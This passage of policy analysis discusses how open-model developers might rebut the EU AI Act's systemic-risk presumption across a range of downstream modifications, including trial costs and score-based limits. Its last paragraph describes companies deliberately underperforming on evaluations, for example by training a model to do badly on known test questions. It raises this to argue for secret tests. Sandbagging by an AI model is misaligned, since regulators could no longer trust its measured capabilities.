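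A rebuttal could work in a similar way. The original developer would ask the Commission to accept its arguments for the base model and for a stated range of modifications. The range might include fine-tuning on up to 100 billion tokens of legal or medical text, but exclude reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A modifier whose changes fell within the range could rely on the acceptance, and any other modifier would have to make its own case. The guidelines don't provide for this. They call for evidence of the model's own capabilities and don't mention what others might do to it. By contrast, the April 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 required developers to take later modifications into account.

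The analogy with Article 43(4) is imperfect because the provider of a learning system controls how it learns and can stop the learning, while the developer of an open model has no control over the data or method that a modifier uses. Somebody would have to check that modifiers had stayed within the range.

The larger obstacle is that the developer would have to know how far each kind of training could change its model. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will be able to set such bounds soon. They explain that, before seeing the new data, nobody can generally guarantee how a deep learning model will change, even when someone is trying to edit or remove its knowledge.

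A developer could run trial modifications instead of calculating a bound, but large trials are expensive. The range would have to extend beyond one third of the original compute to help a modifier that has become a provider. For the model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a trial of that size would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $8.3 million at the chip price above. Three such trials, each on a different kind of data, would cost as much as training the original model.

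Setting the range by test results would be more realistic than setting it by amounts of training, because nobody would have to predict the effect of the training. The Commission could accept a rebuttal on the condition that a derivative stays below stated scores on a fixed set of tests. A modifier would run those tests on its finished model and submit the results, and would need to file full arguments only if the model exceeded a limit. The limits would also remain cautious over time, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, whose scores have been rising.

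This would probably need a change to the Act or at least to the guidelines, since Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities from compute alone. It would also give modifiers a new incentive to get low scores. A company could test its model carelessly, leave out useful tools or even train the model to do badly on the known questions. The AI Office would need to keep some of the tests secret and occasionally run them itself, making a serious attempt to get the model's best performance.
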